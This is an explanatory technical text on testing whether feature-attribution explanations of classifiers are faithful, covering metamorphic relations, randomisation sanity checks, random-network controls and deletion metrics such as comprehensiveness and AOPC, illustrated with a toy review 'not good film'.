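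Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend against evaluating faithfulness with human ratings of explanations or human-provided "gold" labels. One of their reasons is that an explanation method should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. If annotators highlight "good" in "good film", they explain why the review is positive, but not why Model B called it negative.

A team could avoid writing expected answers by testing whether people make better decisions with the heat-maps than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg also have a counterexample to this test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. The maps are useful even though none of them accurately describes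 what the model did.

### Human judgment in an audit catalogue

The problem also arises in guidance for auditors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), published by one of Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes, sets out a long catalogue of checks for developers and auditors. It is still used, for example in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which includes it in a framework for auditing job-matching systems and says it organises an assessment well but requires a lot of documentation.

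The catalogue's section on transparency for users calls for tests of whether explanations have the required properties. Its example is a heat-map for an image classifier. The auditor could use human judgment to decide whether the highlighted areas matter for the classification, and check whether the map still picks out specific areas when the classifier makes a mistake.

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water and fail this check, while a map that traced the most prominent object would pass. When the auditor sees a highlighted boat, either the model relies on the boat or the map is wrong, and the auditor can't tell which from the picture. The check also conflicts with one of the catalogue's own criteria, that an explanation should reflect the model's errors.

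The catalogue also contains better checks. In the passage with the heat-map example, Poretschkin and colleagues tell auditors to consider fidelity, which the catalogue defines elsewhere as the smallest possible gap between the prediction that an explanation suggests and the model's actual prediction. For expert users, they suggest checking that the heat-map weakens along with the model's confidence when the image is distorted. They also ask for a sanity check, such as retraining the model on random labels to see whether the maps change. An auditor who runs all these checks will compare the explanations with the model. But an auditor might report the human-judgment check alone as evidence that the heat-maps are accurate.

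### Testing the model instead of the explanation

People's expectations are a perfectly good oracle for a different question, namely whether the model itself behaves well. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a testing method called CheckList for this purpose. It has three types of test:

- Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known labels. A template can generate thousands of them, such as "I didn't love the food", which should be negative.
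- Invariance tests change something that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and require the prediction to stay the same.
- Directional tests make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for example, should not make the sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on the SST2 film reviews. The three commercial services misclassified at least 98% of test sentences in which neutral words separate the negation from the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". BERT misclassified 74% of them and RoBERTa 30%. In a user study, the team behind a commercial sentiment model used CheckList to find new bugs in its model, which it had already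 tested extensively.

It is legitimate to test a sentiment classifier against the answers people expect, because people decide what an English sentence means. But a heat-map is supposed to reflect what the classifier does, even where the classifier is wrong.

CheckList can still help when a heat-map looks odd. Suppose "film" ranks first in "not good film". A directional test would delete "not" and check whether the probability of "negative" falls. In Model A it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so an explanation that ranked "film" first for that model would be suspect. In Model B it stays at 0.9, which confirms that "not" does not affect the model's prediction and makes the odd map more credible.

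### How many cases, and who chose them

Even with reliable expected answers, a limited number of passes supports only a limited conclusion. ISTQB gives the example of a safety-critical system that must be 99% reliable, with 95% confidence. This takes 299 test cases, all of which must pass. The calculation is short. If the system failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

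which is just under 5%. By the same reasoning, 20 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Twenty examples would already be a generous suite for many heat-map tools.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a representative sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Developers tend to write acceptance tests around memorable examples, which don't support this inference. A large sample also doesn't correct a flawed oracle. If annotators supply the expected top words, 299 passes show that the method agrees with annotators at least 99% of the time, and a good enough word list could do the same.

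Tuning weakens the evidence further. Attribution methods have many settings, including the reference input for integrated gradients and the definition of closeness in LIME, and a developer may try different ones until the tests pass. For example, a test suite might contain five three-word reviews, each with one word that must rank first. Random scores would pass all five tests with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. If the developer tries 200 sets of random scores, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. Real settings don't produce independent random scores, so the true figure would differ, but a pass is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the developer has tried more settings.

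Machine-learning developers guard against this in ordinary model testing by holding back data. ISTQB says the test data must be completely independent of the data used for training and validation. An explanation tool needs the same precaution, so its developer should set some reviews aside until the method and its settings are final.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output they can't predict. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace one solution to a technical report from 1998. Their standard example is a program that computes sines. Few testers would know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but they do know that

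sin(x) = sin(π − x)

for every x. They can run the program on 12, then on π − 12, and compare the results. If the two differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing either value.

The relation can also be an inequality. For example, a search engine should not return more results after the user adds a keyword. When Segura and colleagues tested this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held.

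A wrong program can also satisfy a metamorphic relation. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input passes the sine test. ISTQB warns that metamorphic testing misses some errors for this reason, and that an incorrect relation can create false confidence.

A relation that tests faithfulness has to connect an explanation's scores with the model's output. The previous section used the rule that reordering "not good film" as "film not good" should leave each word's score unchanged. This rule only compares one explanation with another, so a program can satisfy it without running the model. The word-list program passes, for example, because it gives "not" a 1 in any position.

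### Five relations between scores and outputs

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, propose five relations that all make this connection. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict almost equally well but may do so in different ways. Spieker and colleagues built one set for California house prices, with 8 input features, and one for red wine quality, with 11. For each dataset they trained 85 candidate models and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME, shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and recorded how often the outcome violated each relation.

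| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-scoring feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
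| Shifting a feature with a near-zero score barely changes the output or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Leaving ties aside, random scores would violate the first relation about half the time, so both methods' scores carry some information about the models. Spieker and colleagues also compared the full ranking of features by score with their ranking by effect. The rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only about 0.3 for both on wine, compared with about 0 for random scores. They attribute the weaker results on wine to its correlated chemical features, which make the features harder to rank correctly.

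The results in the last two rows look worse, but the explanations may not be wrong. Between 26% and 33% of the features scored as irrelevant still mattered, and the sizes of the scores often did not match the sizes of the effects. However, Model A's Shapley values are 0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good", a ratio of 9 to 1 in size, while deleting the words changes the output by 0.8 and 0.3, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. These Shapley values are correct, yet they violate the fifth relation. They may also violate the fourth, because a score one-ninth the size of the largest could easily count as near zero.

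Shapley values average over many contexts, while these relations concern a change to one feature with all the others in place. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation does not necessarily mean the explainer has failed, and they mention interactions between features as a possible cause. A relation has an advantage over the acceptance test because its assumption about what the scores mean is explicit.

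The third row depends on few cases, because two models had different top features in only 10 to 12% of comparisons with SHAP and 3% or fewer with LIME. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature on every input. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature dominates all of these models or LIME hides their differences. The word-list program is an extreme case of hiding differences, since it gives every model the same top word. However, it would fail the second relation, because deleting "not" lowers Model A's output by 0.8 but does not change Model B's.

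These percentages don't carry over to language models. The study used 50 test inputs and one size of shift, chosen after preliminary experiments, and all 16 housing models belonged to the same family. Spieker and colleagues also caution that shifting a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, a problem that is at least as serious for text.

### Two relations for text

A tester can't shift a word by a fixed amount but can delete it. The first and fourth relations then become:

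ranking: if |aᵢ| > |aⱼ|, then |s(x) − s(x without i)| > |s(x) − s(x without j)|

irrelevance: if |aᵢ| is at most a tenth of the largest score, then |s(x) − s(x without i)| ≤ 0.1

The vertical bars remove the signs, so that a word counts as important whether it supports the verdict or opposes it. The cut-offs of a tenth and 0.1 are arbitrary, and a tester should fix them in advance. For the review "not good film", the results are:

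| Model and explanation | "not" ranks first | Ranking | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, leave-one-out | pass | pass | pass |
| Model A, Shapley values | pass | pass | pass |
| Model A, word list | pass | pass | fail |
| Model B, leave-one-out | fail | pass | pass |
| Model B, Shapley values | fail | pass | pass |
| Model B, word list | pass | fail | fail |

The word list fails at least one relation for each model. For Model A, it happens to rank the right word first, but it gives "good" a score of 0 even though deleting that word changes the output by 0.3. Checking the scores' predictions only required running the model, so nobody had to decide which words ought to matter. XAI-Units was informative for a similar reason, because its expected scores came from networks with known behaviour.

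Shapley values barely pass the irrelevance test for Model A. The score for "good" is slightly more than a tenth of the largest, so the test doesn't count the word as irrelevant. If the cut-off were a fifth, the word would count as irrelevant and the same correct values would fail. Leave-one-out passes both relations by construction, so passing them is no reason to prefer it to Shapley values. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness, which remove several words at once, are less one-sided but still favour methods that define importance by deletion.

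A test can take its expected result from the model and still check the wrong property. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a recent example from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation, a vector of numbers inside a language model, into a short English description, and a second network tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The explanation counts as successful if the rebuilt vector is close to the original, with no human judgment involved. For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the description only has to identify the vector, much as a catalogue number identifies a book, and may still be wrong about what the vector does.

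They contrast this with an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced its answer, "Austin", to an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misunderstood the feature, the model would probably not have given the answer they predicted. Deleting a word is a much cruder intervention, but it can refute an explanation in the same way.

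The product team can therefore keep the format of its acceptance test and change the expected answer:

the highest-scoring word must be the one whose deletion changes the output most

The new test still takes four runs of the model for leave-one-out, and it still catches the misaligned display code. It accepts "not" for Model A and "film" for Model B. The team can also keep the original test, as long as it interprets failures correctly. If the original test fails because "film" ranks first, but the new test passes, the developers should look for the fault in the classifier's training rather than change the heat-map.

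## Randomisation tests: does the explanation depend on the model?

The word-list program from the previous section never runs the model. An evaluator can detect this without knowing which words matter, by keeping the review fixed and replacing the model. If the explanation stays the same after the model loses everything it has learned, the explanation can't have described what the model learned.

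Model A has learned an amount to add or subtract for each word, and another for "not" and "good" together. Replacing these numbers with random ones might give Model R:

s = 0.5 − 0.2 · not + 0.1 · good + 0.3 · film − 0.1 · not · good

To compare two sets of scores, evaluators usually rank the tokens by each set and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tokens and dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For "not good film" the results are:

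| Explanation | Scores for Model A (not, good, film) | Scores for Model R | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.45, −0.05, 0 | −0.25, 0.05, 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Word list | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The first two methods respond to the change of model and the word list does not.

### The procedure

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed this idea for image classifiers, where a "saliency map" scores every pixel. Their weight test works as follows:

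1. Compute the explanation of one class for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Compute the explanation of the same class again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. This is cascading randomisation.
4. Go back to the trained network and randomise a single layer, leaving the others intact. Repeat for each layer to see which ones the explanation depends on.
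5. Compare every new explanation with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity.

In a second test, the evaluator randomises the data by shuffling the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a new network on the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it got more than 95% of its training images right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. The evaluator then compares explanations of the original and new networks' outputs on the same test images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same for a network trained on random diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

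The weight test takes little compute because it needs no training. The label test requires a full training run, but the resulting network has learned something, whereas a network with random weights is unlike anything a developer would use.

### Guided backpropagation and the edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM clearly failed, because their maps did not change however many layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive maps. Guided GradCAM multiplies these maps by a coarser one from the network's last convolutional layer. The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the coarse map alone.

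In the label test, guided backpropagation's explanations changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had learned only random labels.

For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. An edge detector is the visual counterpart of the word list. It traces the outline of a bird, and a viewer who knows that the network classified the image as a bird may mistake the outline for an explanation of that classification.

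Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had become random, and the rank correlation stayed high if the evaluator ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

### Signs and blank pixels

Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. Two of the method's three inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), had already made this point in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had found that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly reran the comparison for integrated gradients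 on handwritten digits and traced the similarity to two choices.

One choice was to take absolute values, which treats a pixel that supports the class the same as one that opposes it. The other was to include the blank background. Integrated gradients multiply by each pixel's difference from the reference, so with a black reference, every black pixel scores exactly 0 in any network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and these shared zeros alone push the rank correlation close to 1.

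| Comparison of trained and random network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the multiplication, since a bright pixel tends to get a large score whatever the gradient. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by random vectors, they got an average correlation of 0.424. They addressed only one method and one dataset, and said they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and unsigned correlations.

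Padding can cause the same error in text. Suppose software pads a five-word review to 20 tokens, and the 15 padding tokens score 0 in both models. If the evaluator takes absolute values and all five words have nonzero scores, the rank correlation is at least about 0.95, even when the two models rank the words in opposite orders. The evaluator should leave out padding before comparing the scores.

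### The same test on BERT

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the weight test on a BERT model trained on the SST2 film reviews. They tested the standard version of integrated gradients and a "local" version that leaves out the multiplication by the input's difference from the reference. On images, the standard version kept about twice as much of its visual similarity after randomisation as the local one. On text, the median similarity to the original scores was close to zero for both versions.

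Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the difference by the way text scores are put together. A token's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and the software adds up the contributions of all of them to get one score:

score of token i = Σ (difference from reference in dimension d) · (average gradient in dimension d)

Suppose a token differs from the reference by 2 in each of two dimensions, and randomisation makes each average gradient either +1 or −1. The absolute contribution of each dimension is always 2, so a map of these absolute values would never change. The sum of the signed contributions, however, can be 4, 0 or −4. Summing removes most of the input's effect on the scores because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Embeddings also lack the visible structure of a picture, so there is less pattern to preserve.

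The contrast between images and text may be smaller than it looks, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured similarity differently for the two. For images they relied mainly on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch, and for text on the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. They also computed rank correlations for the images, and these too fell close to zero once the last layer was random, for both versions of the method.

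They also trained BERT on shuffled labels and found that the explanations looked quite different from the originals. This is encouraging for integrated gradients on text, but the evidence is limited. The main figure shows one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and the averages cover ten sentences.

### How much chance agreement to expect

Small samples are a problem because short rankings often agree by accident. The three words of the toy review have only six possible orders, so a random model reproduces the original ranking one time in six. In general, for two unrelated rankings of n tokens, Spearman's correlation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

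1 / √(n − 1)

For a five-token sentence, the standard deviation is 1/√4 = 0.5. Of the 120 possible orders, 27 give a correlation of 0.5 or more with the original, so the correlation for a single short sentence is very weak evidence. Averaging over sentences divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of sentences, so for 100 five-token sentences it is 0.5/√100 = 0.05.

| Tokens per sentence | One sentence | Mean of 10 | Mean of 100 |
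|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Suppose a method's scores before and after randomisation have an average correlation of 0.2 because some part of them does not depend on the model. That average is just over one standard deviation from zero with ten five-token sentences, and four standard deviations from zero with 100.

The sentence in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' figure has seven scored tokens, counting the start marker. They tried ten random sets of weights per layer and found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images, as the formula predicts, because an image has thousands of pixels to rank. Their results rule out an explanation that stays nearly the same after the weights are randomised, as guided backpropagation did on images, but they can't rule out one that keeps a modest similarity to the original.

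The calculation assumes that the sentences provide independent evidence. They may not be independent if the evaluator uses only one random network, which could, for example, happen to respond strongly to the first token of every sentence. It is safer to draw new random weights several times and check that the average stays near zero.

### When little change is the right answer

A high correlation after randomisation doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may too because there is nothing else to respond to. Their saliency maps would then be alike even if the method described both networks correctly.

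To separate these possibilities, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of each image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit, and another the shape. In another task, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed the test, as the plain gradient did.

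This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, so its failure on ordinary images doesn't justify dismissing it. But the failure still matters to anyone who wants to explain ordinary images, because its maps for them are nearly the same whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example pictures. They conclude from it, more broadly, that the sanity check may be too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between methods.

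In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that even a faithful explanation should stay somewhat similar after the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers discard part of the input, randomising the layers above can't bring it back, so that part should score near zero both before and after.

Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer's random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 image classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. If randomising a layer hardly changes the model, an accurate explanation should hardly change either. BERT has skip connections throughout, so an evaluator who randomises one of its layers should also report how much the model's output changed.

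Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose a layer receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, with the strong ones ten times as large, and multiplies them all by random weights. A theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong activations make a positive total contribution, the weak ones match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time. The parts of the input that produced the strong activations will therefore usually still dominate the output, so a faithful explanation should still highlight them.

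Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the model's weights are randomised, though they do not dispute that explanations should respond to the weights. Guided backpropagation did worse than several gradient methods in the randomisation test, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the effect on the prediction. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the model has any effect on the explanation.

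### Noise that changes with the weights

Another defect of ranking explanations by how much they change is that it rewards noise. SSIM includes a term for how two maps vary together, which is zero on average if the maps are independent noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the maps don't tend to vary in opposite directions, no explanation can have a lower expected SSIM than one with zero covariance. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods rank so highly.

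One can exploit this with a program that explains nothing:

1. Combine all the model's weights and the text of the review into a single number.
2. Use that number as the seed of a random number generator.
3. Draw a random score for each token.

The program gives the same scores whenever the model and the review are the same, so it passes the repeatability test for explanation software. Changing a single weight slightly makes it draw entirely new scores. Over many reviews, their average correlation with the original scores is 0, whether or not the scores keep their signs, so the program passes the randomisation test. It also passes the label test, because retraining changes the weights.

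Yet the program never computes what the model does with its weights. For "not good film" it ranks "not" first a third of the time for Model A, and just as often for Model B, which ignores that word. The word list fails the randomisation test because it doesn't depend on the model, but the test can't distinguish scores that describe the model from scores that merely depend on it.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test to reduce the advantage of noise. Their Smooth version averages the explanations for copies of the input with small random changes (they recommend 50 copies) before comparing the trained and randomised networks. The Smooth version also randomises the network from the bottom up. Smoothing made the gradient methods do worse, as expected, but the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank only from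 about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Smoothing doesn't make the noise program's scores any less random if the seed depends only on the weights, because every altered copy of the input then gets the same scores, so averaging them has no effect.

The Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how evenly the scores spread over a set of bins, using the entropy

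ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy once all the weights are random:

q = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

Suppose one of five tokens has a high score in the trained model and the other four scores fall into the bin around zero. The entropy is then 0.50. If the five scores fall into five different bins after randomisation, the entropy rises to 1.61, and q is about 2.2. The test assumes that a trained model singles out a few features and a random one does not. For the noise program, q should be about 0, because its scores are equally disordered before and after randomisation.

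In practice, random scores did not always come last when Hedström and colleagues included them as a baseline on image classifiers. GradCAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, ranked below them in some settings, though by small margins. The new tests were only slightly more consistent than the old one. Consistency was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether a test's results stay stable under minor disturbances and react to major ones. Averaged over 16 settings, the Efficient version scored 0.65, the Smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61. Interpreting the rise in entropy also depends on an assumption that may fail for text, since a trained model can legitimately rely on many words in a long review.

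All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so they all passed the yes-or-no check.

### Random networks as a control for other tools

Researchers have found similar problems in tools that look inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that researchers should routinely run their methods on random networks and report how often these produce results as good as the trained network's. With B random networks, the p-value is

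p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

*Dead Salmons* applies randomisation tests to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT could predict the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks, because much of the information is already in the token embeddings. In Pythia, a small language model, the later layers held more information about the location of named places than random layers would.

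For attribution methods, the paper suggests testing how well the scores correlate with the measured effects of interventions. The noise program would fail, because its scores predict these effects no better for a trained network than for a random one. But leave-one-out could fail too. Its scores match the effects of single deletions by construction, so every random network ties with the trained one and p = 1. A random network also has correct scores, and a faithful method should find them. The p-value is therefore better suited to claims about what a network has learned than to claims that a method describes networks accurately.

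Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can understand what each feature stands for. The researchers first built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

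They then trained autoencoders on vectors from real language models and compared them with baselines in which they fixed part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
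| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came mostly from a baseline that was only partly random. Its feature directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, which leaves room for a learned component up to 0.6 times the length of the whole. When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training clearly contributes something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, on which partly random features score highly, and not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

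A difference between two models also needs a baseline. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B and mapped which of its internal features were active together before and after. They measured the distance between two maps as the share of their strongest connections that the maps did not have in common. Fine-tuning moved the map by 0.057 to 0.061, but maps from fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. Chen and colleagues also show that, if one treats the original model as another run, k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With their four reruns, the lowest possible p-value was 0.2.

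The label test for attributions has the same weakness. Two classifiers trained on the correct labels with different seeds may produce different explanations, so a change in the explanations after training on shuffled labels is hard to interpret on its own. An evaluator should retrain the model several times on the correct labels, measure how much the explanations vary, and check that shuffling the labels changes them more.

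## Deletion tests: does removing the highlighted words change the output?

The noise program from the previous section draws new random scores whenever the model changes, so a randomisation test can't detect it. A deletion test can, because it compares the scores with the model's behaviour. The evaluator removes the words that the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If those words mattered, the probability of the original verdict should fall further than it does when random words are removed.

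*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes an early deletion test, which altered regions of an image in order of their scores and tracked how the output changed. The standard version for text comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues test a rationale r, a set of tokens picked out as the explanation, in two ways:

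comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without r)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(r)

As before, s is the probability of the class the model chose for the full text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in s when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall in s when only the rationale is left, so a low value is good, despite the name.

For the review "not good film", each possible one-word rationale gives these results:

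| Rationale | Model A, comprehensiveness | Model A, sufficiency | Model B, comprehensiveness | Model B, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| film | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Random word (average) | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.267 |

The word-list program always picks "not". This is the best choice for Model A, but for Model B it scores worse than a randomly chosen word on both measures. Leave-one-out and Shapley values pick "not" for Model A and "film" for Model B, and get the best score for both models.

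The last row is the random control, which shows the score expected from an explanation with no information about the model. Over many reviews, the noise program would get the same score. Without this row, a comprehensiveness of 0.3 for "good" might look respectable. A single random draw is a poor control, though, because it has a one-in-three chance of picking "not" and tying with the best explanation. DeYoung and colleagues average ten sets of random scores.

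The two measures often give different results on real texts. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied them to words that people had highlighted. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotators had marked only one. That one was enough for the model to keep its classification, but removing it lowered the probability of that classification by only 0.001, because the other attack remained. So low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that a model ignored a word. In another case, the model had to compare a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with one in which he is "laying" down. Removing these two words lowered the probability by 0.999, but keeping only these two lowered it by almost as much, so the model also needed the words around them.

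### Removing words one after another

A rationale of fixed size tests only one cut through the ranking. It can also miss redundant words. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful, where deleting any one adjective may change nothing. Evaluators therefore usually remove more and more of the top-ranked tokens and average the results. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If r_k contains the k highest-scoring tokens, and the evaluator tests K different sizes, then:

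AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/K) Σ [s(x) − s(x without r_k)]

AOPC sufficiency = (1/K) Σ [s(x) − s(r_k)]

For Model A, leave-one-out ranks the words in the order "not", "good", "film". Removing them one after another in this order changes the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.1, then to 0.5, where it stays after the third removal. The drops from the original 0.9 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.533. Shapley values rank "film" (0) above "good" (−0.05), so "film" is removed second. The drops are then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.667.

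Keeping the top-ranked words reverses the result. With the leave-one-out ranking, the evaluator keeps "not", then "not good", then everything. The losses are 0.3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.1. With the Shapley ranking, the losses are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. The table shows all six possible rankings.

| Ranking, highest first | AOPC comprehensiveness | AOPC sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not, good, film (leave-one-out) | 0.533 | **0.100** |
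| not, film, good (Shapley) | **0.667** | 0.200 |
| good, not, film | 0.367 | 0.267 |
| good, film, not | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| film, not, good | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| film, good, not | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Random ranking (average) | 0.422 | 0.289 |

The Shapley ranking has the best possible comprehensiveness and the leave-one-out ranking has the best possible sufficiency. No ranking has both.

This happens because "not" and "good" have a joint effect, which adds 0.7 to the probability of "negative" when both are present. Once "not" is removed, "good" is ordinary praise and lowers that probability to 0.1. The Shapley ranking removes the irrelevant "film" next, so the probability stays at 0.1 for another step, while the leave-one-out ranking removes "good" and the probability rises to 0.5. When the evaluator keeps words instead of removing them, keeping "good" helps because "not good" restores the full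 0.9, while "not film" gives only 0.6. Without the joint effect, each word would change the output by the same amount whatever other words were present, and one ranking would be best on both measures.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations even without a word like "good", which supports the verdict in one context and opposes it in another. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features where this happens, although adding a feature never lowers the score.

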